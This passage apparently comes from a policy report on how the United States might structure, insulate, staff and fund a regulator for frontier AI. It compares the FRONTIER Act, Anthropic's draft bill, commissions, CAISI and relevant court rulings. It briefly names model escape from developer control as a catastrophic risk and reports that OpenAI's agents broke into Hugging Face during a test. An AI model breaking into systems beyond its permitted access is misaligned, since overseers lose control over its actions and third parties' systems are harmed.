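The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge decides whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether the model is dangerous, so the court would usually uphold a well-reasoned order. Either side can appeal within 30 days of the judgment. No court can review the order until it is final, except on constitutional claims. In this example, the model is restricted for 43 days before a judge can intervene.

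The Secretary doesn't have to act on the evaluator's referral. The under secretary, who would run the expert office, is consulted but can't block or require an order. Before making a finding, the Secretary must apply the department's published technical methods to the model, but only if the department has published any, so a Secretary who never publishes methods has less to prove.

The bill allows a final order only while a provisional one is in force. If the hearing ran past day 50, the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary couldn't issue a second one without materially different facts. The developer could then switch the model back on even though nobody had found it safe. Congress could fix this by letting a court extend the provisional order for a week or two.

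Even so, this procedure is far better than what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The Secretary would have to give reasons, the restriction would expire, and the company would know where to appeal. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any such restriction imposed another way would be unenforceable. An administration could try to avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as export control, and a court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

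Such an order cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. It binds the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but thousands of people with no connection to either may hold copies.

### An office created in one line

Besides writing rules and licensing evaluators, the under secretary would review every incident report from a developer and read what companies black out of their public reports. The July bill creates this official in a single entry in its list of definitions and provides no budget or special hiring powers. The fees it allows cover only the cost of registering large developers. The June draft gave these duties to CAISI, which would have had money and freedom to pay experts more.

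Critics reasonably found the one-line office hard to take seriously. Someone would have to find a building, hire staff and finish three sets of rules in 180 days. The Secretary would also appoint the under secretary without the Senate confirmation that Commerce's other under secretaries require.

In November 2026 Trahan proposed a revision that would create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. This answers the complaint that the earlier version had no real office. Senators could publicly question nominees about how they would use the position. Senate confirmation also makes a legal challenge less likely, because the Constitution lets a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, and a company might have argued that an official with this much power over an industry was not an inferior officer.

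An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, though, which could matter in a dispute with the NSA. Whether the revision produces a working regulator will depend on the office's funding and its authority to exceed the normal federal pay scale. Congress would have to fund the office separately each year, and without the pay authority the office would struggle to hire people who could judge an evaluator's methods.

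On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a second bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a broad safety bill. An outline is useful for finding allies, but the trouble with the FRONTIER Act's office came from its exact wording, so the new proposal will need the same scrutiny once it has a full text.

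### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These limits are close to those in the FRONTIER Act.

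The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government would first have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic has an obvious interest here, but it also has an argument. An order with no published criteria had just cut off many of its customers and employees from two models. A judge doesn't work for the president and has no stake in which AI company does well. Courts can also move quickly, sometimes granting temporary orders within hours.

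*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A company loses several weeks of business if the Secretary is wrong under the FRONTIER Act, whereas a model that could kill many people stays available if a judge is slow or unconvinced under Anthropic's draft. Letting the Secretary act first seems better when the danger is that large, but 45 days is a long time to go without court review. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act at once and requiring a judge to review the order within a week.

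### A commission, an agency or a department

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, would take the work out of the Commerce Department. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he sketches a body led by a chair and suggests five members in all. It could investigate companies, require regular disclosures, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. Courts could review its rules and penalties, and probably its emergency orders. Congress might tell it to consider costs and benefits when it writes rules.

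He calls these notes tentative, and he hasn't decided whether the commission should license developers or whether AI companies should pay for it. He also sets no threshold for which models it would cover. He would like the commission to be independent of the president but thinks the Supreme Court has probably made that impossible. He suggests that a president could instead promise publicly not to dismiss members without good cause, though no court could enforce the promise.

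Sunstein prefers a commission with several members because they deliberate more and bring more points of view. Deliberation suits rulemaking, where a mistake can last for years, but it suits emergencies less well. Partly for similar reasons, the President's Commission wanted a single administrator at the NRC after Three Mile Island. An AI commission could let its chair sign a short-term emergency order alone and require the full commission to confirm or cancel it within days.

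Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, has also called for an independent agency. His support suggests that the idea isn't confined to people hostile to the technology industry.

The largest proposal is a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar included it in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, in September 2026. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the new Congress.

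If the sponsors are right that nobody can make superintelligence safe, licensing it is pointless, and the government needs an enforcer strong enough to stand up to the Defense and Commerce departments. Such a department would resemble an arms inspectorate more than an aviation regulator, because much of its work would be looking for hidden training runs.

A department would have its own budget and a cabinet seat, but it would not be the most independent body. Cabinet secretaries serve at the president's pleasure and are expected to support the president's programme, so a president who wanted to let a banned project go ahead could replace the secretary.

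### The case for one accountable body

Supporters of a new regulator can point to how the United States handled dangerous models in 2026. CAISI tested them, the NSA set a secret threshold, the Commerce Department issued an order, and the president's advisers argued about it. No single official had to explain the result, and a company or citizen who disagreed had nowhere obvious to complain. A regulator with a clear statute would have to give reasons, and voters and judges would know who had made the decision.

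Existing regulators also can't easily oversee AI systems that aren't products used for a particular purpose. The Food and Drug Administration can examine an AI medical device, and the highway safety agency can recall a self-driving car, but OpenAI's agents belonged to no product category when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. The FRONTIER Act addresses this gap by covering internal use.

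A permanent body would also learn from one case to the next. By comparing developers' reports, it could notice that several had the same near miss and warn the others.

### The case against

A new regulator could easily duplicate or obstruct others' work. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the same week as the FRONTIER Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would also require developers to remain able to slow down or shut off their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a Homeland Security order against a frontier model might be void, because the FRONTIER Act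 recognises no other emergency power unless a law expressly refers to it.

Congress can avoid overlap with existing agencies by moving their powers to the new regulator instead of adding new ones. When it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it transferred consumer protection duties from seven existing agencies. An AI law could make a similar but smaller transfer of the testing and reporting duties now scattered across agencies.

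Moving staff into a new agency is risky. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which then lost experienced staff and part of its planning role. FEMA responded so poorly to Hurricane Katrina two years later that Congress rebuilt much of the agency in 2006, though the reorganisation was not the only cause of the failure. CAISI has a small group of people who know how to test frontier models, and if a new office hires them away, the country might have two weak bodies for a while. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* avoids this risk by leaving the hazard scale to existing agencies, and it models its examiners on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants.

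Another objection is that Congress would be fixing rules before anyone knows what good rules look like. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposed framework, which calls for severe-risk tests, comparable reports and outside audits, all of which depend on methods that don't yet exist. The FRONTIER Act has a milder form of this problem because the under secretary must review the rules for safety plans every year. But the statute sets the computing threshold and defines catastrophic risk, and only Congress could lower the threshold or change the definition. The European Union is already finding that an exemption written for an earlier kind of danger can limit its AI Office.

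The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a new AI regulator in principle. Its scholars, among them Jennifer Huddleston, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already cover much of the harm it could do. They think Congress should identify a real gap in the law before it creates an agency, and then fill only that gap. They also worry that requiring permission favours large companies, which can afford lawyers, over newcomers that might replace them.

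That worry has some precedent. Federal officials controlled airline routes from 1938 until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and they admitted no new major carrier in those 40 years. When Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency license powerful AI, many people noticed that his company, OpenAI, was the best placed to get a licence.

This is a strong argument against a general AI regulator, which would soon be overseeing hiring software and chatbots, but a weaker one against a regulator limited to catastrophes. Liability law makes the company pay after the harm is done, and no developer could pay for an engineered epidemic. The FRONTIER Act also partly avoids the airline problem, since it doesn't license developers and puts the heaviest duties on companies with billions in revenue.

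Cato's concern about permanence is harder to dismiss. Agencies rarely close once they have staff, and the people who depend on them, here including the licensed evaluators, will lobby to keep them. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date that would make Congress look at the evidence again, unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme, which has a seven-year limit.

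## Protecting the body from political and industry pressure

Federal agencies close more often than Cato's worry about permanence implies. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), by the political scientist David Lewis, found that 62 percent of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by 1997, and that a change of party control made closure more likely. His book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) adds that agencies lasted longer if Congress had insulated them from the president, for example by putting a board in charge or placing them outside the cabinet departments. These findings don't prove that insulation works, because Congress may insulate the agencies it values most, which might have survived anyway. They are still a reason to worry about CAISI, which has neither a board nor a statute.

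An agency can also survive for decades while doing what a president or an industry wants. Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers pay too much attention to whether the president can dismiss an agency's head. Because companies have other ways to influence an agency, she also looks at where its money comes from, where its staff work after they leave, which other agencies can overrule it, and whether it can publish information that helps the public resist.

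The Consumer Product Safety Commission shows why a safety body needs adequate staff and freedom to publish, as well as job protection for its members. Its members had fixed terms and legal protection from dismissal, but its staff fell from almost 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. In most cases, it must still warn a company and consider its objections before publicly naming the company's product.

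### The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals

For most of the past century, Congress protected regulators by giving commissioners staggered terms and letting the president dismiss them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. A new president inherited most of the commissioners and had to wait for seats to open. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

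In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members without accusing either of misconduct. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who uses part of that power is the president's subordinate and the president must be free to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority counted all three as executive power. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

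An AI regulator with ordinary powers would do the same three things. Congress could still create a five-member AI commission like the one Sunstein describes, but the president could almost certainly replace its members at will.

The majority also defended the result on democratic grounds. It argued that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and that a commissioner who doesn't answer to the president often answers to powerful members of Congress. This is a serious argument, especially for emergency orders, where someone should take the blame for a mistake. But the power to dismiss officials doesn't by itself make clear who is responsible. Every official involved in the June 2026 order against Anthropic already served under the president, and outsiders still couldn't tell who had made the decision or why.

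On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. President Trump had tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud. She was the first governor a president had tried to fire in the central bank's 111 years, according to *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while she challenges the dismissal. The president needs a substantial cause to remove a governor, and must first give the governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

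The majority in that case relied on history. The first Congress set up a national bank that the president didn't control, and the Federal Reserve descends from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for similar founding-era predecessors when other agencies ask for an exception. An AI commission would struggle to identify a predecessor of that kind.

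### Could a tester or an investigator still be independent?

The Slaughter opinion leaves some room for an independent body that gives no orders. It allows Congress to set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and it repeats an older distinction between suing people and work of an "investigative and informative nature". CAISI's voluntary tests look much more like the second kind of work, as would the work of an AI accident board that only published its findings.

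It is too early to rely heavily on legal protection against the dismissal of board members. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices expect the ruling to apply to the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and issues recommendations but can't fine anyone. President Trump had already dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. A board that could compel a developer to hand over a model would have even weaker protection, because the majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a law against private parties.

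Putting the body in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would be safer. The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could test models that developers agreed to share, check CAISI's work and publish its findings. It couldn't restrict a model, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

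Congress does not always protect such bodies, though. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists wrote well-regarded reports for legislators of both parties. A new majority stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed.

### The dismissal at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC had been the standard example of an insulated safety regulator. Christopher Hanson joined it in 2020 and was appointed by President Trump, according to NOTUS. He chaired the commission under President Biden, and the Senate confirmed him for another term in 2024. That term was to run until 2029, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025).

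In June 2025 President Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in an email that was "effective immediately" and gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". No president had fired a commissioner since the NRC opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

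The commission said it could manage with fewer than five members, and it kept working. The larger effect may be on the members who stayed, who now know they could be fired for an unwelcome vote. This is hard to measure, and no one has shown that it changed a licensing decision.

The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors, also criticized the dismissal, saying that removing commissioners arbitrarily creates uncertainty and could delay new plants. AI developers might come to feel the same way about a regulator whose policy changed whenever the White House pressed it to.

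### What Congress can still require

Congress still designs the agencies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways Congress could limit a president's influence without restricting dismissals.

Congress can require the Senate to confirm the body's head, even if the post is a lesser one that a department secretary could otherwise fill alone. The president then has to consider who can win 51 votes. This protection is weaker when the body has an acting head, as CAISI's recent history suggests.

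A quorum rule stops a commission from acting when too few members are in office. If a president dismisses members, the Senate can keep the commission from acting by refusing to confirm replacements. But a president can also use the rule to shut a commission down by dismissing members and nominating no replacements. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and couldn't decide any appeals during that time. An AI regulator left without a quorum would be unable to act in an emergency.

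Congress could also require more than a simple majority, so that commissioners from the president's party would need a vote from the other party. This would work only if the other party had members on the commission. President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC and left their seats empty, and in that situation a rule that counts only sitting members would offer no protection. If the rule counted all seats, including empty ones, the commission might again be unable to act.

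Procedural rules look more promising. The Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agency decisions, and these rules bind whoever holds the office. For example, a president could replace the Commerce Secretary, but the FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders would still require the new secretary to publish reasons for a final order and defend them in court.

Civil service law protects the ordinary staff below the head. A scientist can normally report an unwelcome result without being fired, but the law does less to prevent a transfer to a dull job, which is what the AEC did to Morris Rosen. The Congressional Research Service warns that the Slaughter ruling may also affect these protections, because courts have long justified them with precedents that the ruling puts in doubt.

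### CAISI and the White House in 2026

None of the dismissal rules ever covered CAISI, so its experience in 2026 is a fair test of what happens to an AI safety body with almost no formal protection.

Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help him manage the center, according to a Reuters summary of a report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

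*The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the June 2 executive order, which set up classified testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see.

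Some secrecy is defensible here. If a report ranks models by how well they break into networks, criminals can use it to choose one. Officials might reasonably want to agree on what was safe to publish before CAISI published anything more.

The pause went further than that reason would justify, and it was selective. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the pause began (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), and the Kimi K3 report was about hacking. So "stopped publishing", the phrase in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, is too strong. A rule against publishing dangerous hacking results should cover a Chinese model that anyone can download at least as much as an American one whose developer can block users. The pattern fits a wish to advertise the weaknesses of Chinese models better than it fits a security rule. It doesn't prove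 such a wish, because CAISI had published no separate evaluation of a new American model since its renaming in 2025.

One complaint came from Ted Budd of North Carolina, a senator from the president's own Republican Party, who wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on June 26. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and company testers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure software. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped.

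A plan emerged in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. That month the president also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar, so the center's senior staff now answered to several officials. By November, former officials said CAISI had been asked to report to the White House informally.

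Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could shape decisions on bioweapons and cyberattacks. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she would rather have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts make policy. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but an outsider would have great difficulty detecting a change because the reports on American models are withheld.

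The argument for moving the body closer to the president is that a small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and the president's advisers apparently did ignore it in June. Presidents listen to people who work near them, and those people often get a larger budget. In Britain, UK AISI gained money and influence from its early link to the prime minister.

But UK AISI kept publishing, and even its evaluation of Mythos Preview and its directors' letter to the prime minister became public, so a body close to power can still speak publicly. The White House could have taken the three officials as advisers and left the testers under NIST's director with a clear right to publish. An informal reporting line is worse than either a formal move or no move, because Congress has no document showing who may change a report.

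### A legal duty to publish

CAISI could lose its public reports so easily because no law required them. The Commerce Department had a scientific integrity policy that banned political interference, but the Secretary can change such a policy at will, and the department rewrote it on August 19, 2026. According to a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version drops commitments to protect data from suppression, delay and alteration, and no longer mentions independent review of methods. A letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) lists NIST among the bodies whose work the change puts at risk. Both letters come from critics of the administration and are mainly about census and economic statistics, but the policy covers the whole department.

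Congress has already given stronger protection to the Energy Information Administration, the part of the Energy Department that publishes figures on oil, gas and electricity. Its 1977 statute lets its head publish technical reports without anyone else in the government approving their substance. This is probably the best model for CAISI, because it lets a body keep the access that comes with being inside a department and still control its findings. The statute also doesn't restrict dismissals, so the Slaughter ruling shouldn't threaten it.

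A president can still punish officials for publishing unwelcome findings. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it released weak job figures. The bureau kept publishing job figures afterwards, though a government shutdown that autumn delayed one monthly report and led the bureau to cancel another. Investors and officials expect the numbers on a fixed date, so they notice any gap. An AI law could create the same expectation by requiring a summary of each evaluation within, say, 30 days of a model's release. Officials who withheld any part of a summary on security grounds would have to send the full version and their reasons to committees of Congress.

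The AI Security and Innovation Act doesn't go that far. It lets the center's director decide whether to publish, but the Commerce Secretary would still have a lot of influence over who the director is.

### Pressure from the companies

AI companies can influence a tester without lobbying. CAISI sees unreleased American models only because their developers agree. A developer that dislikes a report can give the testers less time with its next model, or a weaker version of it, and cite the launch schedule as the reason. Testers who know this may soften parts of a report to preserve the relationship. There is no public evidence that CAISI has done so, but the incentive is obvious, and it grows as the number of important developers shrinks. A legal right to test would remove most of that incentive.

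Staff moves between government and industry are harder to deal with. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving government, and UK AISI has hired several senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These moves are not a sign of misconduct, since almost everyone who knows how to test a frontier model has worked for a developer or might like to.

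Research on other agencies gives mixed answers about how much the prospect of a private-sector job affects officials' work. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later left for private law firms had on the whole been tougher, apparently because a tough record showed their skill. An AI tester might likewise impress a future employer by finding a frightening flaw, which would be fine. The patent result is more worrying for staff who approve things, such as those who license evaluators.

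Federal law permanently bans former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, but it doesn't stop them from working for that company. Congress could require the few officials who sign licences or orders to wait before taking such a job, and leave ordinary researchers free to move.

Funding is the third route for political and industry pressure. An agency that depends on an annual vote in Congress can lose its budget after one unpopular decision. Fees from the companies it regulates avoid this, and the NRC gets most of its money that way. But fees can give the companies leverage too. The Food and Drug Administration negotiates its drug-review fees with the industry every five years, along with targets for review times. Banks could once choose among several federal regulators, each funded by fees from the banks it supervised. Countrywide,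 a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007, five months before it nearly collapsed. Congress later abolished that office.

The danger would be greater in AI, where perhaps five companies would pay nearly all the fees. A sensible law would set the fees by formula, make them compulsory and prevent developers from choosing their regulator. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets the last condition, because it would let developers choose the evaluators who check them.

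A guaranteed source of funding doesn't protect an agency from a head who declines to use it. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its funds from the Federal Reserve so that nobody could cut off its money. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, who was also the president's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

### Oversight from Congress

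An agency needs oversight from outside the executive branch if officials can dismiss its head, cut its budget and withhold its reports. Congress can demand documents, question witnesses and refuse funds, but its weakest point in practice is getting answers. In October 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the secretaries of Commerce and Energy, the two departments most likely to house AI testing. She complained that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests or produced a single document in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

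Lofgren was in the minority, which can't issue subpoenas. Once Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, the committee will be able to compel answers, though a determined department can fight a subpoena in court for years. A safety body may most need oversight when one party holds both Congress and the White House, but oversight is usually weakest then.

Part of the problem is that the commerce, science, energy, intelligence and defence committees are each responsible for only part of AI. In November a senator proposed a select committee, a special committee for one subject, as Democrats discussed how to regulate AI quickly in the new Congress (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026)). The Senate created one for intelligence in 1976 after discovering how little it knew about the spy agencies. Its members and their cleared staff can read secret material,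 and an AI committee would need the same access to check the NSA's classified tests.

A select committee on AI could become an advocate for the industry it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. That committee had more power over its subject than almost any before or since, and its members became some of the nuclear industry's keenest supporters. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had encouraged his staff to testify freely about emergency cooling. He recalled in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a leader of the committee, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973, and Congress abolished the committee four years later. A select committee on AI would do better with members who rotate off after a few years, and the existing committees should keep their right to ask questions.

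### How the hosts compare

Weinberg lost his job even though he worked for a contractor, Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge. His case also weakens a common argument for the national laboratories, that their scientists are safe from politics because a contractor employs them.

Contractor status gives laboratory scientists a little protection. The president can't fire them directly, and a change of administration doesn't replace the laboratory's managers. But the Energy Department approves the director, decides which projects to fund, grades the contractor's performance and can give the contract to someone else. It also controls security clearances, and a weapons scientist can't do the work without one. In 2013 James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers had cleared it, but officials later decided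 it contained secrets. Doyle lost his job the next year in what the laboratory called an unrelated round of layoffs. Contractor staff also lack some of the appeal rights that civil servants have.

The table gives the position after the Slaughter ruling and under current law or, for the FRONTIER Act, the July bill.

| Host | Who can dismiss its head | Money | Who controls publication | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
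| National laboratory | The contractor, often under pressure from the Energy Department | Mostly the department's budget | The department, through classification and contract terms | Contractor's employees, dependent on clearances |
| CAISI inside NIST | The Commerce Secretary | A yearly vote in Congress | The Commerce Department; no duty to publish | Mostly civil servants |
| NSA | The president | A yearly vote, largely secret | The agency and the White House; secrecy is normal | Civilian and military, all with clearances |
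| FRONTIER Act office | The Commerce Secretary | None specified beyond registration fees | The Secretary, who must publish final emergency orders | Civil servants |
| New executive agency | The president | Its own line in the budget | Whatever Congress writes into the law | Civil servants, perhaps on special pay |
| Commission | The president, one member at a time | A yearly vote, fees or both | The members, usually in public votes | Civil servants |
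| Office of Congress | Congress | A yearly vote in Congress | Congress or the office's head | Outside the president's control |

Commissions have lost much of their old advantage over agencies with a single head, but they retain some of it. A president can replace a single head quietly but must dismiss several members in public to control a commission, and a member who disagrees can publish a dissent before leaving.

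The gaps in the CAISI row are the easiest to fill. Congress could establish the center in statute, require Senate confirmation of its director and give it the same right to publish as the Energy Information Administration, all without relocating its staff. A president determined to take control of the center could still do so, but would have to do it openly.

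## Staffing, funding and starting the body

A statute could protect CAISI's reports, but CAISI also needs people to run the tests. In December 2025 it advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Applicants had to be US citizens, which ruled out many of the AI researchers working in the United States. They had less than four weeks to apply, and NIST would read only the first two pages of a résumé.

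### What each host can pay

Most federal scientists are on the General Schedule, the government's main pay scale, or on a scale tied to it. The highest grade pays $169,279 to $197,200 in Washington, according to the 2026 table from OPM, the federal personnel office. The grade has ten steps, but the top five all pay the same because of a legal cap.

An independent commission doesn't automatically pay more. The NRC has its own pay scale, but its *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which covers the Dallas area, stops at the same $197,200.

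IFP notes that NIST can get around the pay cap by using special categories for senior scientists, though these mostly add tens of thousands of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands. The America First Policy Institute puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000, roughly what a cabinet secretary earns. Congress has let the bank and securities regulators set their own, higher pay scales. It could do the same for a new AI agency, but the agency would need that authority in its statute.

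A national laboratory has more room to pay well. The government will reimburse a laboratory contractor more than $600,000 a year for one employee's pay, though laboratories pay most of their scientists far less.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal pay cap in total compensation, and pay senior researchers five times the cap or more.

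| Employer | Approximate yearly pay for an AI researcher |
|---|---|
| CAISI, or the NRC | Up to $197,200 on the normal scale |
| Federal government, with exceptions | Up to about $250,000 |
| National laboratory | Set by the contractor; reimbursement capped above $600,000 |
| UK AISI | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) |
| AI company, new PhD | About $390,000, including shares |
| AI company, senior researcher | Nearly $1 million or more, including shares |

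UK AISI has recruited a large technical team even though its best-paid researchers earn about as much as the American cap allows. It adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary, and for some grades the allowance makes up about half the total. Pay in London is generally lower than in San Francisco, so UK AISI competes against lower salaries. Even so, its record suggests that CAISI's salaries are a smaller problem than its lack of money for posts and its unsettled leadership.

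CAISI can also bring in people without putting them on the federal payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers, and IFP suggests borrowing staff from other agencies or through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. That law lets universities and some nonprofits lend employees to the government, usually for up to two years at a time. Companies can't use it, so it doesn't put a developer's staff in charge of testing that developer's model. But a team of borrowed staff has to replace its experienced people every couple of years.

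Security clearances cause further delay. In September, CISA's chief said the agency had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance as it tried to rebuild after staff cuts the year before (DiMolfetta, 2026). A good researcher with an offer from an AI company may not wait months for a clearance. A laboratory or the NSA can start with people who already have one, while CAISI could start new staff on unclassified tests.

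### Appropriations and fees

CAISI's funding depends on a yearly vote in Congress, and the amounts involved can vary widely. For 2026, the Trump administration asked for a $325 million cut to NIST, while a House subcommittee proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, according to MeriTalk. The final agreement gave NIST $1.85 billion. Federal Budget IQ reports that it allowed "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

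The president's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget, and the current stopgap law expires on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISI can't safely hire on the assumption that it will receive the $27 million. The period its loan covered has also ended. The British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

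The Commerce Department could help before Congress acts. IFP says about 70 percent of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible, and that other agencies could buy tests from CAISI. But taking money from other NIST research would create resentment inside the agency, and agencies that buy tests could stop at any time.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how fees could work. It charges a company a little over $300 an hour for reviewing its applications and inspecting its plants. It raises most of the rest through annual fees of roughly $5 million for each operating power reactor. A 2019 law requires these charges to cover nearly the whole budget, except for certain activities such as some international work. The law also limits the annual reactor fee, because otherwise the remaining plants would pay more each time one closed.

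Congress still has to approve the NRC's spending every year, even though these fees cover most of it. The fees go to the Treasury and offset the cost to taxpayers, which makes a larger budget easier to approve. Some bank regulators can spend their fees without an annual vote, which protects their funding better but gives Congress less control.

AI developers could easily afford a similar charge. If five companies shared the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need, each would pay $16.8 million, about 1 percent of yearly revenue for a company that barely qualifies as very large under the FRONTIER Act. A flat charge would be better than an hourly one, because charging by the hour would give the developer a reason to object to a long test and the tester a reason to prolong it.

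Fees can't cover everything, because a new body needs money before it can send its first bill, and DeepSeek wouldn't pay for CAISI to test its models. Congress would have to fund the start-up and the testing of foreign models from general tax revenue.

### A worked budget

The cost of testing depends mostly on five numbers:

staff = releases per year × risk areas × person-weeks per test ÷ working weeks per person

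cost = staff × yearly cost per person

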